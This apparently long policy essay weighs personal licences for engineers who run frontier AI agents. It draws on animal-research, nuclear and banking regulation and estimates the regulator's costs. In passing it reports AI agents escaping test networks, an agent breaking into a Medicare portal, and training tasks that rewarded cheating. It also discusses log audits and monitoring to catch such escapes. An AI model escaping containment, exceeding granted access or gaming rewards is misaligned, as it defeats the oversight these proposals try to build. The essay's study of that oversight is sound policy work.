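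The person who starts a run cannot be its only supervisor, because agents work for too long for one person to watch. According to Anthropic, each run in its four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Whoever started the longest one would have needed to sleep before it finished. Animal researchers must arrange care for times when nobody from the experiment is present, and an AI licence could similarly require a named person to be on duty for as long as the agents run. At each handover, the new supervisor would confirm what the agents were doing and how to stop them.

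Supervisors would also have too many agents to follow closely. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once in August 2026. If a company with that many employed 1,000 licensed supervisors in eight-hour shifts, each would be responsible for about 90 agents. They would rely on software to flag suspicious behaviour, and it would be wrong to blame a supervisor for an escape the software missed. The laboratory must remain responsible for providing adequate monitoring, including enough people.

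Agents also hand tasks to other agents. If one agent starts ten more, which start a hundred, the person who launched the first may not know that the others exist. *Risks of AI Scientists* suggests logging each session under a user's licence number, which would help here. Every new agent could inherit the number of the person who launched the first, and the system could refuse to start an agent without one. This would identify a person to question, but it would not prove that they were at fault.

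### Blaming junior staff

The strongest objection to personal licences is that they would give companies someone to blame. An evaluation engineer starts an experiment that her manager designed, on a network that another team built, to meet a deadline that an executive set. If the agents escape, her name is on the log. The company can dismiss her, report her to the regulator and announce that it has dealt with the problem.

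The danger is real because junior staff often control the last step but not the conditions in which they take it. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on large numbers of automated tasks and uses software to flag those that might reward cheating. In an account of its training methods, the company reported that human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed these warnings, and flawed tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have. By the spring of 2026, it was also producing new tasks faster than its systems could vet them. An investigator who looked only at the dismissed warnings could blame the reviewers, even though individual reviewers do not set that pace.

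The animal research record is somewhat reassuring because, on the 2024 figures, the regulator saves its sterner letters and notices mainly for institutions. Personal licence holders received more remedies than anyone else that year, but most of these were advice. The regulator went beyond advice in 36 cases, 34 of which involved a breach of the establishment's licence. Only four involved a breach of a personal licence, and in two of those the establishment was also in breach.

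The figures do not show how universities and drug companies discipline their own staff after a breach, and an employer can sack a technician whatever the regulator decides. The animal cases also do not show how senior the licence holders were. AI companies may have more reason to look for a culprit, because an escape can attract worldwide publicity, which a case involving a trapped mouse usually does not.

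Anthropic took the opposite approach to blame after its July incidents. It called its review a "blameless postmortem", an inquiry that looks for faults in the system instead of culprits, and treated the repairs as if it alone were responsible. A blameless review makes it easier for staff and partners to admit mistakes, but it can also mean that no one faces consequences for a serious failure, particularly when the company conducts the review itself. Anthropic has since given the nonprofit evaluator METR access to its records for an independent investigation and allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

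A licensing law could keep much of the benefit by separating honest mistakes from concealment and recklessness. An engineer who misread a setting and reported it the same day might need retraining. One who knew the network was open and started the agents anyway could lose their licence. Before penalising either, the regulator would have to establish that the person had the duty, the knowledge and the power to act differently. If a manager had refused to give the engineer time to check the network, the engineer would have lacked that power, and the manager should answer for what happened.

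The law would also need a way to hold the manager accountable. The regulator can penalise a research lead through the project licence, but the executive who sets the project's deadline may not hold a licence. British financial regulation deals with this by making named senior managers responsible for particular parts of a bank, and the accountable executive on an AI laboratory's licence could have a similar role.

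Finally, the engineer needs protection from her employer. If she could contest the loss of her licence before an independent lawyer, as animal researchers can, she would be able to show that others were at fault. That would not protect her job, but the laboratory licence's ban on retaliation against whistleblowers could also cover anyone who refuses to start an experiment that their own licence does not allow. The regulator would also have to question her separately from her managers, because the company would otherwise control most of the evidence about what she knew.

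## Whether a personal licence makes researchers more careful

Identifying who was responsible for an escape does nothing to prevent it. A personal licence would be worth more if it also led people to run fewer reckless experiments, meaning ones that put outsiders in serious danger without good reason, whether or not the people in charge noticed the danger. It might do this in four ways:

- It screens out people who are unfit for the work. The regulator needs a record or a test that predicts who will be dangerous.
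- It teaches people how to work safely. This helps if accidents come from ignorance and someone knows a safer method to teach.
- It deters carelessness, because holders fear losing their licence. They must believe that the regulator would find out and act.
- It lets its holder refuse an order. The holder needs a clear rule to cite, and the employer must be unable to find someone else to do the job.

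Most licensing systems use several of these at once, so evidence that a system works rarely identifies which part deserves the credit.

### Turning people away

The US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls dangerous pathogens and toxins, uses personal checks mainly to screen people. Before anyone may handle anthrax bacteria, for example, the FBI searches its records for serious criminal convictions, links to terrorism and other grounds for exclusion listed in law. Approval lasts at most three years.

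A search of records can flag only people who already have a record. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins, who died before any trial, had kept his access to the bacteria for years after the FBI checks began.

The checks also don't protect against honest mistakes, which can't be predicted from a criminal record. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, sent anthrax samples to less secure laboratories, believing the bacteria were dead. Their method of killing the bacteria was inadequate, and dozens of colleagues may have been exposed.

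Britain screens people in finance for competence as well as character. Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after the financial crisis, and it began with banks in 2016. A regulator must approve senior managers, such as chief executives and heads of finance, before they start. Firms must certify every year that each employee in the tier below whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers is fit for the job.

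The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the safety of banks and insurers. According to its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the PRA received 1,360 applications to approve senior managers in the year to September 2020, and it had never formally rejected one. The screening may still have had an effect, because firms withdrew 98 applications that year, probably including some that the PRA was about to refuse, and they may never have put forward their weakest candidates.

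Firms must also get references covering a candidate's last six years of work, to stop people with bad records from moving quietly between employers. In the PRA's survey, 85% of firms thought the references they received were mostly or always good enough to judge a candidate by. But firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment, and the PRA worried that references might sometimes penalise people unnecessarily. Former employers may leave out an adverse comment if they know it could end someone's career.

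Regulators now propose to approve fewer senior managers in advance. For some appointments, firms would only have to notify the regulators. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings that the change could let unsuitable people into senior posts.

In frontier AI, screening would be weak at first. Hardly anyone has a disciplinary record for mishandling AI agents, because no authority has kept such records. The regulator could turn away people who failed the practical exam, but it would have little basis for judging who would be careless after passing. A central register would become more useful as it recorded more breaches, since a laboratory could then check whether an engineer who used to work at another company had lost a licence.

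### How much training helps

Control room operators at American nuclear reactors hold one of the most demanding personal licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each operator for a particular plant. Candidates sit a written exam and an operating test, partly on a simulator. Once licensed, they must keep training and take a new operating test every year.

Licensed operators were on duty at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a stuck valve let cooling water escape from a reactor. They misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated criticised the control room's design and the companies and regulators involved. It also found that the operators' training had paid too little attention to serious accidents. Their licences were evidence that they could run the plant in normal conditions, but not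 that they could handle an accident like this one.

The industry used realistic simulators much more after the accident. Their effect is hard to measure because plants also changed their equipment, procedures and management. Every American power reactor must have licensed operators, so there is no unlicensed group for comparison.

Economists have better comparisons for ordinary occupations, because American states set different rules for the same job. Several studies have found that stricter rules do not improve quality. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) compared the dental health of new Air Force recruits from states with stricter and looser licensing of dentists. Stricter licensing raised prices but did not improve the recruits' teeth. *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (Angrist and Guryan, 2008) found that compulsory tests for teachers were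 associated with higher pay but not with better-qualified teachers. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) found that customers of an online marketplace for home repairs paid more in states with stricter licensing and were no more satisfied.

Midwives are an exception. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and estimated that licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%.

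These results are compatible, because the study of dentists compared stricter licences with looser ones, whereas the study of midwives compared a licence with none. The first basic requirement may do more good than later additions. Frontier AI is closer to the midwives' case, since nobody needs a licence to run agents. But examiners of midwives could require hygiene that doctors already knew would prevent infections. An AI exam could likewise require good practice for passwords and network connections, but there is no equivalent yet for recognising an agent that is about to get round its controls.

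### What licensed animal researchers get wrong

Records from British animal research show which mistakes people still make after they have trained and qualified. The Animals in Science Regulation Unit sorted its 146 confirmed cases of non-compliance in 2024 into six types.

| Type of breach | Cases | Typical problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking the limits of a project licence | 68 | Researchers misunderstood what the project allowed, or failed to keep to it |
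| Inadequate care | 54 | Equipment failed, or staff left an animal trapped in a cage lid |
| Missing or wrong personal licence | 11 | Someone worked on a species or used a technique that their licence did not cover |
| No food or water | 9 | Daily checks missed the problem |
| Unapproved room | 2 | Staff used a room for a purpose that the establishment licence did not allow |
| Poor records | 2 | An establishment had no register of the animals it had killed |

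The regulator lists misunderstanding first among the main causes of the 68 project breaches. In one case, 22 mice lost more weight than the project allowed because researchers had misunderstood how to calculate the loss. In others, people took too much blood, gave too many injections or kept animals past the permitted age. Inadequate monitoring and weak systems at establishments also contributed.

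All licence holders have to study the law, but a general course cannot teach them the limits of a project written two years later. The regulator's remedy is to make sure everyone on a project knows exactly what it allows, and to check each planned experiment against the licence. An AI engineer would similarly need a briefing on each new project. The laboratory could ask each engineer five questions about the project's limits, such as which machines the agents may reach, and let nobody start a run until they had answered all five correctly.

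Only one of the summaries of the 11 personal licence cases clearly describes a person with no licence at all. In at least six, including one involving 739 mice, the person seems to have had a licence that did not cover the species or technique. The regulator advised training providers to stress that people who pass a course must still get their licence before they start, so some trainees had probably missed that step.

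Most of these breaches did little harm. They involved 22,204 animals, of which 189 suffered more than brief, mild pain or distress. More than 15,000 of the animals were in a single building where the temperature and humidity controls failed. The number of breaches is therefore a poor guide to how often people were reckless.

The figures cannot show what would happen without licences. Nobody may lawfully do this work unlicensed, so the regulator has no unlicensed researchers to compare with licensed ones. Licensing might have prevented thousands of errors in 2024 or none, and either is consistent with 146 cases. Some of those cases exist only because of the licences. If Britain abolished personal licences, there would be no more cases of people working outside them, even though nobody would have become more careful.

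Comparing years is not much better, since the totals also depend on what establishments report to the regulator. They reported 101 of the 146 cases themselves. A laboratory that trains its staff better may recognise and report more breaches.

### The threat of losing a licence

Sharma expects professional licences to make engineers very cautious, because breaking the rules would put their livelihood at risk: "when your license is on the line, you don't cut it close". Losing a licence affects the engineer personally, unlike a fine on a large company, and the engineer cannot escape the consequences by changing employers.

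How much a personal licence deters carelessness depends on the chance of losing it as well as its value. Suppose a licence is worth £500,000 in future earnings, and skipping a safety check carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it. The expected loss is £500, which could easily be less than a bonus for meeting a deadline. If the chance were 1 in 20, the expected loss would be £25,000.

In animal research, the chance of a serious penalty looks small. Of the 68 cases in which people broke project limits, 67 ended with nothing more severe than an inspector's advice, and so did all 11 personal licence cases, including one involving 739 mice. Egan's petition also reports no fines or prosecutions in ten years.

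Penalties for individuals in finance are also uncommon. Firms must notify the regulators when they formally warn, suspend or dismiss someone, or cut their pay, for breaking the rules of conduct. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers, who held approximately 7,850 roles between them, and 104 about people in the tier below. It called these numbers modest but said it was difficult to know how many there should have been.

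That uncertainty affects any test of deterrence, because a low number of penalties could mean either that the threat of punishment is working or that nobody is catching misconduct. Bonus cuts are also hard to interpret. From 2014 to 2018, banks and insurers reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to reduce the bonus of someone responsible. The PRA could not tell whether the new regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent, because its rules on pay predated it.

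Harsher penalties would not necessarily make researchers more careful. People who expect to lose their careers over an honest mistake have a strong reason to hide it, and an unreported gap in a test network stays open for the next experiment. The threat of losing a career is most useful for deterring deliberate shortcuts.

### Refusing an order

If a manager tells an unlicensed engineer to start an experiment without checking its containment, the engineer can raise only a personal objection, which the manager can treat as an obstacle to the schedule. Sharma argues that professional standards would protect the engineer from such pressure, because a company that forced someone to break them would risk legal claims.

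Sharma compares AI companies to hospitals. A hospital's board sets the budget, administrators allocate resources and heads of department hire the doctors, but none of them can make a cut that would force doctors to commit malpractice. Sharma also expects AI companies to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give the companies a financial reason to keep engineers out of risky situations.

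But this protection is of little use to someone the company can replace. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes this problem as a conflict between three parties. Society wants ethical AI. The company wants profit and has to survive in its market. The developer, as a member of society, also prefers ethical AI but needs the job more. The paper's example is a hiring tool that turns out to discriminate against minorities. Correcting it would make the product perform worse, and developers who complain may be told that someone else can do their work.

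A social dilemma, in their definition, exists when society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but people don't because each would lose too much by doing so. A developer who refuses to build the tool loses their job, and the company builds it anyway. Putting an ethicist on the team does not solve this, because the ethicist is also an employee.

Strümke and colleagues conclude that AI development must become a single profession with a compulsory licence, at least for medium- and high-risk systems. If every possible replacement is bound by the same code and could lose their licence for breaking it, a company gains little by dismissing the first developer who refuses to break it.

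A code of conduct has to bind nearly everyone to be effective. Suppose 20 engineers could run an experiment, and each would independently refuse with a probability of 90%. All 20 would refuse only about 12% of the time (0.9^20), so the company would find a willing engineer about 88% of the time. If each would refuse with a probability of 99%, all 20 would refuse about 82% of the time. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because a published code would push them all in the same direction, as it is meant to.

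The rule must also be specific. An engineer who can cite a condition such as "check every outside connection before starting" is in a much stronger position than one who thinks an experiment is unethical.

AI agents weaken this mechanism in a way that Strümke and colleagues did not consider in 2021. A company may not need a second engineer if an agent can set up the experiment. Making a licensed person responsible for what the agent does would preserve the right to refuse, but one compliant licence holder using many agents could then replace a whole team. The regulator would have to limit how many agents one person could answer for.

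The case for refusal rests mainly on reasoning and the example of medicine. Strümke and colleagues based their account partly on conversations with developers who approached them at conferences. They acknowledge that professional codes might have less effect than they expect, and that medicine's codes are not foolproof.

Experience with reactors also suggests that a personal licence may not make people more careful. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room staff, including licensed operators and their supervisors, had been sleeping on duty. The commission found that shift managers had either known and condoned it or should have known. The staff were all bound by the same rules, but they had developed a shared habit of breaking them. An AI company whose engineers all skip the same check could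 have the same problem.

### A decade of accountability in finance

The financial regime is the nearest thing to a test of personal accountability as a whole. For its 2020 evaluation, the PRA surveyed a balanced sample of 140 firms, as well as individual senior managers. Among respondents, 94% of the managers and 96% of the firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry.

These figures are less persuasive than they look because firms were answering a survey from their own regulator, and the PRA itself advised caution for that reason. In *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, a critical article for a professional body in finance, Reid objected that the sample was less than 10% of the firms the PRA regulates. A small sample can still be accurate if it is well chosen, so the firms' incentive to please the regulator matters more.

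Bank employees, who had less reason to flatter the regulator, reported a modest improvement. The Banking Standards Board asked them whether senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and the share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. However, the survey covered more people over time. Other reforms after the financial crisis could also have caused the rise, and no similar group of banks stayed outside the regime for comparison.

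The government has since decided that the regime's annual certificates are not worth keeping in their present form. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports on a consultation that drew 58 responses. A large majority wanted to remove the certificates from the law. Big firms described thousands of yearly assessments with no clear benefit, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority thought it strengthened individual responsibility below the most senior level.

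The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, made smaller changes first, and most of those in its *PS26/6* (2026) took effect in April. In October the FCA and the PRA proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Employers would still have to check their competence and suitability. The FCA admitted that regulators might have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, which would raise risk. The plan depends on a bill that was still in the House of Commons in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

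HM Treasury found no clear evidence of benefit from the certificates, but it did not compare certified staff with similar people who had no certificate. Its finding therefore does not show that the certificates failed to make people more careful. Many of the respondents were also firms that bear the cost, and the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents the proposals as support for growth.

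For the certificates, a bank also assesses its own employee each year, and the result may repeat what its personnel files already contain, whereas the AI licence considered here would require an engineer to find real gaps in a network while an outside examiner watched. The experience in finance is a reason not to let that exam become an annual form that the employer fills in.

The reform keeps senior managers' personal duties, although regulators would approve fewer managers in advance. The evidence is also better for these duties than for advance approval. In an internal survey in 2019, around 70% of the PRA's supervisors said that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Supervisors increasingly ask a firm to name the senior manager who will deal with a particular risk. An AI regulator could likewise ask a laboratory to name the senior manager responsible for containment.

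### Competition between companies

The most serious doubt about personal licences is that reckless experiments may begin with decisions made by executives, not engineers. Executives choose how fast to develop a model, how many people will test it and when it must be ready. If a rival is about to release something better, they may halve the testing time. The engineers can then follow every rule they were taught and still have too little time to notice a problem.

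Mittelstadt similarly criticised ethical codes for AI professionals for drawing attention to the faults of individuals and away from the failures of businesses and their business models. Licensing engineers could have the same effect if a government did it instead of regulating companies.

Strümke and colleagues recognise that companies also face a social dilemma, because a company that slows down for safety may lose its market to one that does not. They argue that solving the dilemma for developers would also solve it for companies. If no company can find engineers willing to do a certain kind of work, none has to fear that a rival will do it. They add that rules for companies alone would lead companies to look for loopholes.

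Sharma answers the point about executives differently, arguing that boards and managers set priorities but rely on engineers to judge whether a plan is safe or feasible, because they lack the expertise themselves. If the profession had enforceable standards, the engineers' judgement would limit what the board could demand.

Both replies are convincing for acts that a rule clearly forbids. If no licensed person may give agents internet access without a second check, every company covered by the law loses the same few hours, and none gains by skipping the check. A rival in a country without the licence would still gain by skipping it, so this reasoning is weaker when companies compete across borders.

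Neither reply deals well with larger decisions, such as training a much more capable model or handing more research to agents. Such a decision might break no rule that binds an individual. Engineers may also agree with it, in which case they would have no reason to use a right to refuse. Many own shares in their company, and some may sincerely believe that the world will be safer if their company wins. Strümke and colleagues assume that developers want to act ethically and are afraid to, but they also cite research in which developers often regarded ethics as someone else's problem.

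It also does not help people who do not know about the danger. The staff who ran Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had no reason to refuse to use an open network, because they believed it was closed. Better training might have led someone to check.

The table shows which kinds of recklessness a personal licence could plausibly reduce. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, because nobody has tried such a licence in AI.

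| Kind of recklessness | Likely effect | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer does not know how to find a way out of a test network | Large | A practical exam that examiners keep up to date |
| A researcher misreads the limits of a project | Small | A separate briefing on each project |
| Someone knowingly skips a check to save time | Moderate | A real chance of detection, and a regulator that acts |
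| Someone with a record of serious breaches moves to another company | Moderate | A shared register and honest reports |
| A manager orders an engineer to break a clear rule | Moderate | A licence for every possible replacement, and protection from dismissal |
| An insider intends to cause harm | Small | A previous record that a check can find |
| A company starts a dangerous project to keep up with a rival | Very small | Rules for projects and companies |

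A regulator could test the first of these ratings when it introduced the licence. Not everyone could take the exam at once, so the regulator could choose at random who trained first. A few months later, it could plant a harmless fault, such as a forgotten outside connection, in the test networks of trained and untrained engineers and count how many noticed it before starting their agents. If training cut the share who missed the fault from 20% to 10%, a trial with about 200 engineers in each group would have a roughly 80% chance of detecting the difference. The engineers should not know which day the fault would appear, because people are more careful when they know someone is testing them.

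## What the system would cost and how breaches would be found

The system would need skilled staff to plant faults in engineers' networks, review projects, visit laboratories and run exams. Britain does the equivalent work for animal research on a small budget and relies heavily on laboratories to report their own mistakes.

### What the animal regulator costs

The Animals in Science Regulation Unit had the equivalent of 33.8 full-time staff at the end of 2024. Annual fees fund the unit, and they brought in just under £5 million in the year to March 2025. Each establishment paid £1,007 for its own licence and £329 for every person who held a personal licence there at any point in the year.

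| Licence | Number at the end of 2024 | Annual fee | Income this implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 13,311 | £329 | £4.38 million |
| Establishment | 134 | £1,007 | £0.13 million |
| Project | 2,315 | None | None |

Personal licences therefore supply about 97% of the fees. Actual income was nearly £0.5 million higher than the table implies, probably because establishments also pay for people who gave up their licences during the year.

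The regulator's report lists its spending as £4.9 million in one table and about £4.55 million, including depreciation, in another. At the higher figure, the system cost £311 per licence of any type, about £36,600 per establishment, or less than £2 for each of the 2.64 million procedures in 2024. Inspectors spend much of their time on project applications, which bring in no revenue, so the fees for researchers pay for the review of their projects.

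A system funded this way loses income when the number of licences falls. The Animals in Science Committee's *Minutes of the 50th Meeting* (2026) record a plan to raise both fees by 16% from 6 April 2026, partly to replace income lost for this reason.

An AI regulator that charged for each researcher could lose income while its workload grew. If a laboratory replaced half its licensed engineers with AI agents, it would pay half as much for personal licences, although the agents might run far more experiments. The fee would also give the laboratory a reason to make each licensed person responsible for more agents. A charge for the computing power used in licensable experiments would increase as laboratories ran more of them.

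### An estimate for AI

No AI regulator of this kind exists, so any cost estimate depends on assumptions. In the low case below, the law covers ten large developers and a modest number of projects. In the high case, it also covers 40 smaller laboratories, such as those run by universities and contract testers, and much more of the developers' everyday work with agents.

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
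| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed laboratories | 10 | 50 |
| Licensed people | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| New projects each year | 200 | 1,000 |
| Amendments each year | 400 | 2,000 |
| Decisions per reviewer each year | 40 | 20 |
| Project reviewers | 15 | 150 |
| Laboratory inspectors | 20 | 140 |
| Examiners, one for every 200 licensed people | 10 | 50 |
| Other staff, one for each specialist | 45 | 340 |
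| Annual cost of a specialist | £250,000 | £500,000 |
| Annual cost of another employee | £90,000 | £90,000 |
| Computing and test equipment | £5 million | £50 million |
| Total annual cost | About £20 million | About £250 million |

The animal regulator handles roughly two amendments for every new project, and the table uses the same ratio. In the table, AI reviewers have five to eleven working days for each decision, far more than animal inspectors have, because a safety case takes longer to check than a familiar procedure. In the high case, ten inspectors work at each of the ten largest developers and one at each smaller laboratory. The £90,000 is close to what the animal regulator spends per employee on pay and related charges.

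Specialist pay is the least certain cost. The regulator would need people who can find a security flaw in a test network before an AI agent does, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

The budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, provides a check on the total. According to DSIT, the government's science department, the institute had £66 million in 2025–26 and is planned to have £60 million a year until 2029–30. It has more than 100 technical staff, so it spends at most about £660,000 per technical employee, including grants and research. At that rate, the 45 specialists in the low case would cost about £30 million and the 340 in the high case about £224 million. These totals are close enough to the estimates to suggest that the range is reasonable.

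The institute's budget is also growing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises it an additional £120 million but doesn't say over how many years. If the money were spread over four years, the institute's budget would rise to £90 million a year, more than four times the low case.

A government could build the regulator around the institute, which had tested more than 30 advanced models by mid-2026, according to DSIT (2026). But the institute gets its access to these models through agreements with developers, who might tell it less once it could refuse them a licence. The law would have to replace those agreements with a duty to cooperate.

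Divided equally among the laboratories, the regulator's cost would be £2 million each in the low case and £5 million each in the high case. Either amount is less than 1% of the $1 billion a year that Ball and Ramakrishnan used to define a frontier developer, but it could exceed a university group's entire budget.

Charging the companies the full cost of the system would create a conflict of interest. If ten companies paid equal shares, the regulator would lose a tenth of its income by closing one of them. The animal regulator oversees 134 establishments, so losing one would usually matter much less. Governments still like to pass these costs on. The Human Tissue Authority's *HTA publish licence fee levels for the 2025 to 2026 business year* explains that the regulator had to raise its fees by between 6% and 15% on average, partly because its department was cutting its grant by around half.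 An AI regulator would be more independent with a guaranteed public budget, which the Treasury could recover through a levy on the industry.

### The cost to laboratories

Delay could cost a company much more than fees. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 advanced chips as a typical number for training a frontier model. The animal regulator's limit for one round of review is eight weeks. If 100,000 chips stood idle for that long, and each cost £2 an hour, the company would lose about £270 million, which is more than the proposed regulator would cost for a year in the high case.

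A sensible company would apply early or use the chips for something else, so the real loss would be smaller. Even so, saving money on reviewers would be a mistake. Ten more would cost at most £5 million a year, and a large developer should be willing to pay several times that for a faster answer.

The 64 chips in the imaginary agent programme would cost only about £170,000 over the same eight weeks. For a small laboratory, the researchers' time would matter more than the cost of the chips, particularly if their funding ended on a fixed date.

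The paperwork looks manageable. In the low case, one of the ten laboratories would have 200 licensed people, 20 new projects and 40 amendments a year. Its paperwork would take about 700 working days a year, assuming that an application takes 15 working days to write, an amendment takes three, and each project runs for six months with two study plans a week that take two hours each to write and check. Five days of training for each licensed person would add another 1,000 days, bringing the total to about 4% of the licensed staff's time.

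Supervision could cost more. If the law required a named person to be on duty whenever agents were running, each round-the-clock post would need about five people to cover nights, weekends and holidays. A laboratory running ten experiments would need 50 supervisors if each experiment had its own supervisor on duty, or ten if one person could safely watch five experiments at once. The regulator would have to decide how many experiments one supervisor may watch, and that decision might affect a laboratory's costs more than the licence fee would.

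### How the animal regulator finds breaches

The animal regulator keeps its costs down partly by relying on laboratories to detect most breaches. Its annual report records how each of the 146 confirmed breaches in 2024 was found.

| Source | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The establishment reported a possible breach | 101 | 69% |
| A project leader's report under Standard Condition 18 | 36 | 25% |
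| An audit | 4 | 3% |
| The regulator's licensing team | 3 | 2% |
| The regulator's advice team | 1 | Less than 1% |
| An annual return of procedures | 1 | Less than 1% |

In 137 of the 146 cases, the regulator learned of the problem because the laboratory reported a possible breach or an unexpected result. This is partly a success, since people admit mistakes more readily when the usual response is advice, which was the only remedy in 75% of cases. Only about one in 70 reports under Standard Condition 18 led to a finding against anyone.

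The breaches came from 45 establishments, and the other 89 had none on record. Some of those 89 may be very careful, while others may not notice their mistakes or may hide them. To tell them apart, the regulator needs evidence beyond the laboratories' own reports, and audits provide little of it.

The regulator audited 68 establishments in 2024, about half the total. An audit normally means a day on site, though five were remote. Only ten were unannounced, and at that rate an average establishment could expect a surprise audit about once in 13 years. An auditor can see a faulty ventilation system during a visit, but will probably not notice that a researcher gave some mice an extra, unrecorded dose three months earlier.

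The compliance team had four inspectors. If they had split the year's 2,466 Standard Condition 18 reports equally, each would have had nearly three to read every working day, in addition to carrying out audits and investigations.

Slaughterhouses are an example of closer supervision. The Food Standards Agency has official vets working inside them, and slaughterers need a certificate of competence. The agency's *Annual animal welfare report 2025/26* records that 37 slaughterers had their certificates suspended and eight lost them that year. The animal research regulator listed no suspensions or revocations among its remedies for 2024. The slaughterhouse figures show that a British regulator can withdraw a worker's permission fairly routinely. The contrast does not prove that resident inspectors cause more penalties, because slaughterhouses differ from laboratories in many ways.

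### The debate in Parliament

MPs debated the report on 3 February 2026. Westminster Brief's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit* (2026) reproduces the speeches. Seamus Logan of the Scottish National Party, who opened the debate, pointed out that audits had found only 3% of the breaches and said this could "hardly be described as a robust inspection system". He doubted that a few more inspectors would change much.

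Ruth Jones, a Labour MP, feared that there were far more breaches than laboratories reported. The regulator had 12.2 inspectors, 8.2 in licensing and four in compliance, for the 15,626 personal and project licences she cited. That is about 1,280 licences per inspector, which is a heavy load. Jones gave the number of inspectors as 8.2, or about 1,900 licences each, which left out the compliance team.

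Alicia Kearns, speaking for the Conservatives, asked whether a letter of reprimand could deter people from serious failures of care, and wanted penalties stronger than "a written rap on the knuckle".

The minister, Sarah Jones, replied that the number of inspectors would rise from an average of 14.5 in 2023 to 22 by March 2026. A written answer in January, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2026), had given 14.5 as the figure for the end of 2017, so one of the dates is probably wrong. The increase would be 80% from the 12.2 inspectors at the end of 2024. Jones also promised to look into whether the regulator carried out enough unannounced audits, and offered MPs a meeting with it.

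In a later answer, also published by Parallel Parliament, she said that the regulator had increased its number of inspectors and planned more surprise audits. It had carried out ten in 2022, 14 in 2023 and ten in 2024. But on 9 March officials told the Animals in Science Committee that the revised audit programme was still on hold while staff moved into their new roles.

### What an AI inspector could check

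Self-reporting would be weaker in AI than in animal research, because a laboratory can report only the breaches it knows about. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal, whereas a technician who visits the mice every day will usually notice a dead one much sooner.

AI experiments can leave much better records than animal experiments. If a laboratory kept complete logs that its AI agents could not alter, an inspector could read every command an agent gave last month, whereas an inspector of animal research cannot watch an injection that has already been given. The regulator could therefore audit past AI experiments without anyone's cooperation on the day.

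Random sampling could detect common breaches. If an inspector read the logs of 300 randomly chosen runs and found no unreported breach, she could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all runs contained one she would have recognised. But the worst breaches may be much rarer. Anthropic found three incidents when it searched 141,006 test runs. If each had involved one run, a random sample of 300 would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

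To find rare incidents, the regulator would have to search all the logs with software and have people read whatever the software flagged. The regulator should run its own search, because a company may not look for a problem it has not thought of. Part of the computing budget in the estimate is for this search. The regulator could also plant a few fake breaches in the logs, without telling the analysts, to measure how many they miss.

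### People who never apply

Logs don't help the regulator find someone who works without a licence and keeps no records for it. In the February debate, the Labour MP Navendu Mishra suggested that illegal animal experiments might be going on undetected. The 1986 Act reduces the opportunity for such experiments by also requiring breeders and suppliers of certain laboratory species to hold establishment licences. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a rule for companies that sell or rent out chips.

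The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that such rules could work. In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an article from their newsletter written when GPT-4 was among the most advanced models, they attack the idea that only licensed companies should build the most capable AI. Their argument runs as follows:

- Malicious developers will ignore the law, so the government has to find them.
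- It could make data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power.
- But the cost of training a model with a given ability keeps falling, so the government would have to watch ever smaller customers, in every country.
- Eventually too many people could afford to train such a model for anyone to police them. Licensing would buy a few years at most.

Their example is Falcon, then one of the best open models, which took 384 chips 60 days to train, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that would cost about $800,000 to $2.3 million. They estimate the cost at less than $1 million, since large customers get discounts.

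They also report that training an image recognition system to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, the cost halves about every 15 months, and a $1 billion training run would take nearly 13 years to fall to $1 million. The cost of training language models may have fallen faster. Even so, falling costs alone would leave a regulator a good deal of time.

The more pressing problem is that well-funded companies give their models away. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

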